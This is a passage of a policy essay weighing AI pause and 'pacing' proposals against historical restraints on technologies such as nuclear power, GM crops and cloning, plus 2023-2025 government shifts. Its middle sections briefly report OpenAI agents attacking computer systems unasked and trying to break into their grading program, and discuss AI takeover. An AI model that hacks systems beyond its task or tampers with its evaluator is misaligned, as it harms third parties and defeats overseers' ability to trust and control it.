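Accelerationists could draw more support than they do from Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops. The official pause ended after less than six years, but European farmers still grow only one modified crop, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. In 2015 the European Union let each country ban cultivation, and more than half did so. The chemical company BASF had already moved its plant biotechnology headquarters from Germany to North Carolina in 2012. Farmers elsewhere now plant modified crops on about 200 million hectares, and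 Europe imports large amounts of the harvest as animal feed.

The economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that genetically modified crops raised yields by 22% on average, with larger gains in poor countries. Europe, which has productive farms and plenty of food, probably lost less than that. In December 2025 its negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the strict rules, 27 years after approvals stopped.

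Human reproductive cloning comes closest to a permanent worldwide halt. In February 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies. An American commission recommended a ban that would expire or come up for review after three to five years, but Congress never passed one. Nobody is known to have cloned a human baby, even in America, which has no national law against it.

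Governments have prevented human reproductive cloning without a global police force, which counts against the claim that only a tyranny could keep a technology from being used. But few people want a cloned baby, and the method is dangerous, since Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts. Research on animals and on cloned human cells has continued. The ban has therefore required people to give up very little, which is probably the main reason it has lasted.

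A scientific taboo can also end quickly. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the first proposal for geoengineering to 1974 and the end of the taboo on researching it to 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke it. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold. Opponents still stop outdoor experiments by arguing that nobody has shown them to be safe, though only experiments could show this.

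### What made the difference

The table compares the cases.

| Restraint | Length | End condition | Work in other countries | Resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American reactor construction | About 35 years without a new start that anyone finished | None, and no formal ban | Yes | Barely, from 2013 |
| German nuclear exit | Since 2011, complete since 2023 | None | Yes | No |
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months | A meeting to set safety rules | Very little | Yes |
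| Gain-of-function funding | 3 years | A policy for reviewing experiments | Yes | Yes |
| Supersonic flight over American land | 52 years until the order to repeal | None | Yes, mostly over oceans | Not yet for airlines |
| Approval of modified crops in Europe | Nearly 6 years | Labelling and tracing rules | Yes | Imports yes, farming barely |
| Human cloning | 29 years so far | None in most countries | No known births | No |

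The three restraints with an end condition formally ended within six years, while the others lasted for decades. This supports the idea that a pause should come with terms for ending it. It doesn't prove that the terms caused the restraints to end, because people who expect to resume are more likely to set such terms. Asilomar's scientists, for example, wanted to resume their experiments, while most German voters didn't want nuclear power back.

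In nearly every case, the technology continued elsewhere. This kept humanity from losing it permanently, but often didn't persuade the country that had stopped to start again. Germany didn't return to nuclear power even though France kept its reactors running next door, and Europe kept restricting genetically modified maize even though American farmers grew it. A rival's success may put less pressure on a government to lift an AI pause than Belrose expects, unless the rival also gains a military advantage.

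### How far the cases apply to AI

Seven cases are too few to yield a probability, and they are not a random sample. AI Impacts set out to collect technologies that people had resisted, and most of those on its list, including modified crops and human genetic engineering, have not been investigated yet. The list also leaves out attempts at restraint that failed from the start. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it and tested a bomb three years later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews studies that draw warnings from that failure, including that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

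None of the technologies in the table was as commercially attractive as AI. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. Replacing coal with nuclear power would save thousands of lives, but the power company can't charge for the cleaner air. AI companies expect to charge for much of what their systems do. This should make an AI pause harder to start and harder to sustain for generations. Enforcement is harder too, because anyone can recognise a reactor under construction, while a data centre training an AI system can look like one updating a search engine.

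The harms people feared from these technologies were also smaller than those some people fear from AI. The danger from nuclear power grows with the number of plants, so a country that builds half as many cuts its risk roughly in half. AI Impacts notes that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case restraints as incomplete as those on nuclear power would not be enough. Greater fear could also make people keep a pause on AI for longer than they kept any of these earlier restraints.

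Whether the caution was a mistake depends partly on the size of the danger. Most estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, run from about 4,000 to some tens of thousands, and coal smoke kills more people than that every year. A 1% chance of extinction by AI amounts to 83 million expected deaths, about four thousand times the highest annual toll that AI Impacts attributes to America's lack of reactors.

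## What the slowdown proposals ask for

None of the best-known slowdown proposals since 2023 asks that AI never be built, although Verdon described the choice as building it or never building it. Some, however, have no end date, and several leave unclear who would decide to start again. These terms matter because restraints on earlier technologies that came with terms for ending them were over within six years.

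### Six months, then a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 called for a halt of at least six months, during which labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories said they did not want to pause AI in general. No major lab carried out the halt.

The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Six months would have been a short delay, but the letter set no maximum. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused, and did not say what would end it. A nervous government might have waited for rules that ensured safety beyond a reasonable doubt, which nobody can write even now.

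Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the dangers of 2023's models to studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". In the terms of the four-number test, he thinks a pause then would have left the risk from AI almost unchanged. If so, even a tiny chance of the pause becoming permanent would have made it a bad idea.

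In October 2025 the institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably. The statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether scientists agree or how much public support is enough.

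The condition about public support could hold the technology back long after scientists were satisfied. In 2014 the Pew Research Center found that 88% of the American scientists it surveyed thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, but only 37% of the public did. The institute's own poll on AI doesn't settle whether the public would ever agree. It found that 64% of American adults thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it, but that figure doesn't separate the two groups.

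### A treaty and an indefinite pause

Yudkowsky and Soares want far more than a pause by the labs. They published a draft treaty of unlimited duration to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a fuller version, which cites Asilomar as a precedent. It would prohibit training any system with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 probably needed, and have governments ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could still use existing AI.

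A treaty of unlimited duration is not necessarily permanent, because the governments that signed it can end it. Yudkowsky and Soares also still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute in 2000 to build it, and he hopes people with enhanced intelligence might one day do so safely. But treaties tend to last. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

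Whether the treaty is reckless depends mostly on how dangerous AI is. If, as Yudkowsky and Soares more or less believe, going ahead now has a 95% chance of killing everyone and a long halt would cut this to 30%, then going ahead keeps 5% of the future's expected value. A treaty with a 90% chance of lasting forever keeps 7%, since there is a 10% chance that the halt ends and a 70% chance of surviving AI after that. The treaty is therefore still better than going ahead. With the milder figures in the first section, slowing stopped being worthwhile once the chance of a permanent halt passed about 4%. Accelerationists who call the treaty too risky therefore disagree with its supporters about the danger of AI at least as much as about treaties.

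Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, would ban less. Constantin reports that Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules, but that the companies blocked them for years and now "a more blunt intervention" is necessary. He proposes an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Labs could still sell access to their existing models, and could use the time to make those models more reliable and help repair weak points in critical infrastructure.

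He would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which weakens the charge that a pause would kill people by blocking cures. He added that the leading labs, apart from Google, have few people working on healthcare, and that some have one or none. His critics can reply that general-purpose AI will do more for medicine than specialised tools, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is right, a great many people could die because of an open-ended pause, even with the exemptions.

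### Pacing instead of pausing

By 2026 many people inside the industry wanted something milder, which they called pacing. In the *Pacing the Frontier* letter that July, more than a thousand employees asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers reach a given level of capability, in one country or worldwide. The employees proposed no limit or date, and left the decision about whether to slow down for later.

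A month earlier, Anthropic had asked labs to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. In September Amodei argued that it was time to slow down. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, and had tried to break into the program grading them. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

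Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

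He gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, where he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Two of its five parts could slow them directly:

- **A waiting period.** A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen this substantially.
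- **Capability thresholds.** A company could not train or deploy a model past a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match.

*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists the other three as risk assessments, compulsory testing and the embedded evaluators. The testers would have the power to block training inside a company as well as releases.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes limiting how much of their computing power companies use to make AI more capable. The cap would be 15%, compared with 64% in one of the paper's illustrations, and companies could use the rest for customers and safety research. They would report how they use their chips, and independent auditors would check the reports. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway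 burst of AI improving AI, by about a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to adopt something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty. Accelerationists who call pacing the first step towards a ban could cite this as evidence.

Amodei does not want that ban, but other supporters of pacing want very different things. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, so its opponents accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want. He considers a pause a blunder because he thinks development would resume later in a worse position, but he likes the idea of speeding up or slowing down according to how well institutions cope.

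| Proposal | Scope | Length | What would end it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Time, and probably shared safety rules | Labs, or governments if labs refuse |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | No date | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not stated |
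| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty, 2025 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Unlimited | A decision to end or change the treaty | Member governments |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Automated AI development | None, since it asks only for tools | Not applicable | Governments, later |
| Amodei, September 2026 | The pace of progress at leading labs | Perhaps a year or two | Safety work catches up | Labs, then governments |
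| Amodei, November 2026 | Using new models to build better ones, and training past thresholds | 60 to 90 days per model at first, and no limit for the thresholds | Time, or enough progress on safety | A qualified agency |
| Hendrycks, November 2026 | The biggest training runs | Indefinite | No date set | Governments |

### How much time the waits would add

Anthropic adopted a waiting period of 14 days for itself, although Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) also reports that the company postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to at least January.

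Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, was as angry about the 14 days as he was about Bostrom's models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that it takes six more generations of models before nobody can stop AI, and that no progress happens during each 14-day wait, which gives a total delay of 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving through fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, and he now thinks 85 would have been a better figure than 50.

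By the same calculation, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI by 12 to 18 months. That is probably an overestimate, because older models could still help with research during the wait. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If a new model's help accounted for all of that gain, losing it for 90 days would delay progress by about 45 days. Over six generations, the law would then delay AI by six to nine months. As models do more of the research, the delay from each wait would rise towards the full 90 days.

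Even the longest of these delays is too short to give Andreessen's murder charge much force. By the same break-even sum, an 18-month delay is justified if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 1.1 percentage points, even if AI would have saved everyone who died in the meantime. Amodei expects a year or two of work to reduce the danger greatly, so by his estimates the delays easily pass this test. The agency's power to lengthen them is a bigger worry, because he sets no upper limit.

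### "Run as fast as you can"

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told AI companies to "run as fast as you can" at a San Francisco conference in September where Amodei also spoke. Huang said new regulation was unnecessary because companies could simply wait to release a product until they knew it was safe. The Guardian's report of the conference appears in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

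Huang's advice doesn't address the harm AI systems could do before they go on sale. OpenAI's agents attacked other systems while a program was still grading them, and a system that escaped during training could do harm before its release. Amodei's proposed law would therefore cover training and use inside the company. Huang's advice also suits Nvidia's interests, since Nvidia earns more when labs buy more chips, and Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China.

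The day before, President Trump had phoned Huang, who was on stage at another event. Trump called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" and said a slowdown would benefit only China. Whether that is true depends partly on what keeps America ahead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks America's main advantage is that it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, not that its models are a few months ahead. More computing power can run more AI researchers and workers, so it matters more as AI improves, and pacing might slow America little or not at all overall. The argument could be weaker if China pooled its computing power and America could not, or if export controls failed, and Parrack considers both cases.

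Lifland, Halstead and colleagues add that slowing American AI development would slow China too. Chinese companies train some of their models on the output of American ones, and may steal American algorithms, so slower American progress would leave them less to learn from. If this is right, China would take longer to catch up than its current lag suggests.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replied that the labs are already free to slow down. He is right that one company can slow down alone, as Anthropic did without a law. But the gap between its 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends suggests how much a company fears losing its place. Amodei noted that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Rivals could ease that fear by slowing down together, but Amodei says some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition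 law restricts deals between competitors.

Sacks later called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported, meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, as in Andreessen's theory of bootleggers. The plan's terms somewhat weaken this charge, because they would bind Anthropic before a small rival. Amodei also says states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued. A company trying to capture regulation would normally want the opposite on both points. Still, compulsory testing and resident evaluators might deter a newcomer close to the frontier, and a firm that helps write the thresholds can choose ones it expects to pass.

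In these remarks, neither Huang nor Sacks argued that pacing would permanently leave the world without AI, and Trump's warning about China assumes that someone will keep building it.

### Slowing down to go faster

Some accelerationists might support pacing for their own reasons. Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that pacing would help AI development go faster. He sums this up as "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a military saying that people who move carefully finish sooner because they make fewer mistakes.

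The claim is easy to test with a rough model. Suppose pacing delays AI by L years. Suppose also that a serious accident would provoke a ban lasting B years, and that pacing lowers the chance of the accident by c. Pacing then brings advanced AI sooner, on average, when

c × B > L.

If an accident would lead to a ten-year ban, a one-year delay reduces the expected time lost when it lowers the chance of the accident by more than ten percentage points. For a six-week delay like Anthropic's, the threshold is only about 1.2 points. If the ban would last only three years, as the suspension of funding for gain-of-function research did, the threshold for the one-year delay is 33 points.

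Accidents have sometimes set a technology back for a long time. In 1999 an eighteen-year-old, Jesse Gelsinger, died in an American gene therapy trial. Many researchers and investors left the field, and American regulators did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. The Fukushima accident also set back nuclear power in Germany.

The model works less well if people react mildly to accidents. OpenAI's agents hacked into another company and nobody imposed a ban, although the incident helped persuade Amodei and others to slow down. The model also leaves out an accident that kills everyone, after which there would be nobody to impose a ban. This omission understates the case for pacing, so Rao's argument can persuade someone who cares only about speed and thinks extinction impossible. Someone who wants AI as soon as possible has strong reason to fear a public backlash.

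### Whether the labs mean it

The most vocal supporters of pacing in September also run the companies racing to build AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed Amodei's essay within days. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter, the same month he incorporated his own AI company.

rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, posted on LessWrong, thinks people should ignore whatever the labs say about risk. The leaders of the same companies signed a statement in 2023 that called extinction from AI a danger, then went on to build faster. They also released several stronger models in the weeks after they agreed to pace the frontier. The record does count against them, though the 2023 statement said only that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and did not mention slowing down.

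Several critics suspect a commercial motive. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026), Albergotti suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. The investor Michael Burry called the push for a slowdown "self-serving" and said that warnings of danger work as hype before companies go public. He also argued that large language models are not AGI, so there is nothing meaningful to slow down. If he is right, humanity would lose almost nothing from a pause, and the accelerationist claim that caution is the greatest existential risk fails along with the labs' warnings.

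Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, mocked Amodei for claiming in 2019 that a much weaker model, GPT-2, was too dangerous to release. OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, held back the full model for nine months before releasing it. LeCun is right that the fear was exaggerated, but this was also a small example of a cautious delay that ended when the harm did not appear.

The political scientist Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but doesn't trust him to set the pace. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale. Karpf also objects to Amodei's comparison between resident evaluators and bank supervisors,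 because bank supervisors matter only when the government can punish the bank. The November plan partly meets that objection, since the testers could block training and releases, but Congress would have to pass it first, and bills of this kind have not yet become law.

Other critics doubt that Amodei has faced up to what he is doing. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis, suggests in the title of *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026) that Amodei's effort was bound to fail from the start. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability, but says Anthropic is racing to superintelligence while trying to lead a second race towards better safety. Amodei concedes part of this, admitting that his strategy works best for the leading company and that being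 ahead speeds up the whole field.

Anthropic's voluntary steps do carry some cost. It postponed its next model, paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved, and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff into safety and security work. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, so the company can drop them. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's shares were about 8% higher in early trading on the day he announced the plan. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that shareholders expected the delay to cost them much.

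OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki also wants to slow down. In *Pacing consensus* (2026), the writer Robin Sloan quotes him saying that no lab has solved the problem of controlling AI well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established". This at least gives a condition for ending a slowdown, though the labs would have to agree on what the bars are.

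If the labs are insincere about slowing down, accelerationists have more reason to fear concentrated power but less reason to fear stagnation. If the labs do not mean to slow down, there will be no pause that could become permanent. If they want rules that keep out competitors, the likely result is a few rich companies building AI. Verdon would hate that, but humanity would still have the technology.

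### Where the charge fits

The charge of permanent relinquishment fits the employees' letter least, because its signatories want only the ability to slow down, which might never be used. The charge also doesn't fit Amodei's waiting period in its initial form, since the wait for each model ends after a fixed time and the company can keep training throughout. Nor does it fit most of the 2023 letter, except for the moratorium that governments were to impose if the labs refused to pause.

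The claim comes closest to fitting the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. They may want superintelligence eventually, but future governments that inherit the treaty might not. It would be enforced worldwide and would outlaw research towards superintelligence, and stigma could make the ban harder to lift with each generation. But the treaty would probably fail as computing became cheaper, so calling it a permanent ban assumes that it would work far better than most treaties.

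The worry also applies, less strongly, to proposals that are vague about when they would end. Under the *Statement on Superintelligence*, opponents could always say that the consensus was not broad enough or public support not strong enough. Hendrycks's pause has no end date, although the labs' revenue from existing models would give them money and a motive to lobby for its end. Amodei's thresholds could lead to an indefinite pause by Barnett's third route, in which AI stays legal but an agency always asks for a little more evidence of safety.

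Supporters could remove much of this worry by naming the body that decides and adding the sunset clauses that Carlsmith suggests.

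## How governments came to treat caution as the danger, 2023 to 2025

Governments would have to enforce any waiting period, cap or treaty on AI, and in November 2023 they seemed willing to consider such measures. President Biden had just ordered companies to report on their most powerful AI systems, and Britain was hosting ministers from around the world to discuss whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In February 2025 the American vice president told a summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. That month Britain removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, and the European Commission moved to drop a proposed law that would have made it easier to sue over harm done by AI.

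The officials behind these changes had come to describe caution as a danger, but they mostly feared that their own country would lose wealth, jobs or power, a more ordinary fear than those in Verdon's physics or Bostrom's models.

### Biden's order and its repeal

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, writing that AI holds "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* describes Biden's order as setting broad requirements on safety, security and civil rights. The strictest, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to tell the government and share its safety test results. That threshold was a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and no company was then known to have trained a model so large. The order did not cap the size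 of models or require permission to train or release one.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, according to the notes to the US Code on CounselStack. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Trump saw caution as a threat to America's lead in AI, and the new order described Biden's policies as "barriers to American AI innovation". It made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy and required officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order, then suspend, revise or cancel anything that conflicted with that aim.

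Trump did not name a single barrier. In a later order he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry", but in the fifteen months it lasted, American companies released several generations of stronger models and spent heavily on data centres. The administration argued more persuasively that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Collecting reports on large models does make it easier for a government to license them later, so the worry was reasonable, though it concerned rules that nobody had yet written.

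Biden also wanted America to win the AI race. Six days before he left office, he signed an order to speed up the building of AI infrastructure and keep the country economically competitive. Trump replaced it in July 2025 with his own order on data centres.

### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series Britain had begun. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said, in a speech The Spectator printed as *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He thought people at such conferences were often "too risk-averse", and that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety".

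Vance warned that restricting AI now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations" and would unfairly help the companies already in the lead. He advised governments to ask who benefits when a very large company requests a safety rule. This argument is a shorter version of Andreessen's theory of Baptists and bootleggers. Deseret News (2025) reports that he called content moderation "authoritarian censorship", and the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) presented the whole speech as an attack on European rules.

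The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of regulation based on the precautionary principle. The speech was more moderate than its best-known line. Vance said that not all concerns about safety would "go out the window", and that his point was about where governments should focus.

America refused to sign the summit's final statement. Britain did not sign either, but its reasons had little in common with Vance's speech. Its government said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

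The change of subject lasted through the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. There, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, recalled that Vance had tried to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). According to MeriTalk, the declaration from Britain's summit concentrated on safety and fair access, while the one from New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary measures".

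### The plan to win the race

In July 2025 Kratsios, David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). They wrote that America was in a race for dominance and that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards. They called the opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose" and AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". In the White House (2025) announcement, Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable". According to Axios (2025), the plan gave companies permission to go as fast as they liked in the name of global competition.

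The plan consisted of recommendations, but Trump signed three orders the same day. They sped up permits for data centres, promoted exports of American AI, and stopped federal agencies from buying chatbots that the administration considered ideologically biased.

A good deal of safety work survived, usually under the heading of national security:

- **Understanding AI systems.** Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio admitted that even experts often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. They asked the Pentagon's research agency to fund work on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and on controlling AI systems.
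- **Testing.** They wanted government scientists to test the most powerful models for help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The body in charge was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had been the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025.
- **Dangerous genes.** Laboratories with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The government would enforce this instead of "relying on voluntary attestation".
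- **Chips.** The government would tighten controls on sending advanced chips and chip-making equipment to rivals.

The rule on DNA is stricter than the voluntary one it would replace, so the administration did not oppose all caution. It accepted caution about enemies, terrorists and stolen technology but rejected caution that slowed American companies.

One passage in the plan weakens the case for hurrying. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wrote that the main obstacle to AI's full potential was slow adoption, especially in large organisations such as hospitals, rather than a lack of good models. They listed distrust and a "lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards" among the causes. If they were right, a modest limit on the most advanced models would have done America little harm in 2025, and clear rules might have helped hospitals use the models they already had.

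The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, collected experts' comments on the plan in its *Noteworthy* (2025). Vivek Chilukuri pointed out a tension between announcing that America wants dominance and asking allies to build on American technology. Foreign governments already worried about relying on American cloud companies, and talk of dominance gives them a reason to look for other suppliers.

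### Fifty sets of rules

Without a federal AI law, states had begun to write their own. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He wrote that to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He argued that fifty different sets of rules were hard to follow, especially for start-ups, that some state laws forced developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some states were in effect regulating companies beyond their own borders.

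A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump gave the Justice Department thirty days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had ninety days to list the most burdensome ones, and states with laws on the list would lose some federal money for broadband. Other agencies would consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI.

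Congress had refused earlier that year to stop the states from regulating AI, and Chilukuri thought the administration was using federal money to get a similar result. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

The complaint about fifty sets of rules is fair, but it only supports having a single national rule, which could be strict or lax. Trump asked for one that was "minimally burdensome". His only example of a harmful law was Colorado's, which concerns discrimination in matters such as hiring. He did not discuss any law meant to prevent a catastrophe.

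### Britain renames its institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including America and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also agreed to consider the value of "pro-innovation" and proportionate regulation. A few days earlier Sunak had said Britain would not rush to regulate. He set up the AI Safety Institute to test models but gave it no power to stop a company from releasing one.

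In February 2024 a House of Lords committee concluded in *Large language models and generative AI* that the government was paying too much attention to the wrong dangers. The committee's chair, Tina Stowell, said Britain must not miss opportunities out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks", and the committee warned that the country could miss an AI "goldrush". The committee considered it almost certain that no existential risk would materialise within three years, and highly likely that none would within ten.

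The committee asked for mandatory safety tests of the riskiest models and warned the government against letting large companies shape the rules for their own benefit. A Lords committee can only advise, so no legal change followed.

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak organise Bletchley, went further in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025, which he wrote for the new Labour government. He told ministers that Britain's light regulation was a strength to protect, and that if regulators did too little to encourage innovation, the government might create a central body with a "higher risk tolerance". The prime minister, Keir Starmer, accepted all fifty recommendations and said Britain must "win the global race".

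The British government did put a figure on the cost of caution. It cited an estimate that AI could add up to £47 billion a year to the economy on average over a decade, if the country adopted it fully. That is nearly £700 a year for each person in Britain, and a government has good reason to want it. But getting those gains five years late would make Britain poorer for a while without permanently limiting its future.

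On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and not on "bias or freedom of speech". He also said its work would not change. The new name suited Washington, but the institute kept its staff and continued its tests.

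Britain's Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. By the end of 2025 it had not published a bill.

### Europe's fear of falling behind

The European Union, by contrast, already had an AI law. Its AI Act took effect in August 2024 and introduced its requirements in stages over several years. A month later Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's economy that the European Commission had requested. He blamed weak productivity growth largely on Europe's failure to build big technology companies. He counted about a hundred EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks, and complained that many of the laws "take a precautionary approach". One of his examples was the AI Act's extra rules for models trained with more than a set amount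 of computing power.

On 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI liability directive it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have helped people who sued over harm done by AI. If a company had broken its safety duties, a court could have presumed that this caused the harm, unless the company showed otherwise. Judges could also have ordered companies to hand over records about risky systems. The Commission said it was withdrawing the directive because there was "no foreseeable agreement" among those who had to pass it. It did not say that caution was dangerous. Europeans can still sue under a revised law on defective products, which now covers software.

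The fear of caution was plainer in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a single law amending many others. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that small firms were "often held back by layers of rigid rules". The proposal would delay the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Instead of applying from August 2026, the requirements would start once technical standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 for most systems or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay would not affect the rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025 and require developers to assess risks that include losing control of a system.

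The European body's proposal to slow something down included both an end condition and a last date. Very few of the AI pauses described earlier have either. Draghi's request in September 2025 was looser. He urged the EU to pause the high-risk rules until officials better understood their drawbacks. He was applying the precautionary principle to laws instead of machines, by asking people to prove a new rule harmless before using it.

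### Whose future the documents are about

None of these documents contains the claim that caution about AI threatens humanity's future. The nearest phrase is in Draghi's report, where he calls Europe's weak growth "an existential challenge". He explained that if the EU could no longer give its people prosperity, freedom and peace, it would have lost its reason to exist. He was describing a threat to a political union, not to the survival of its people.

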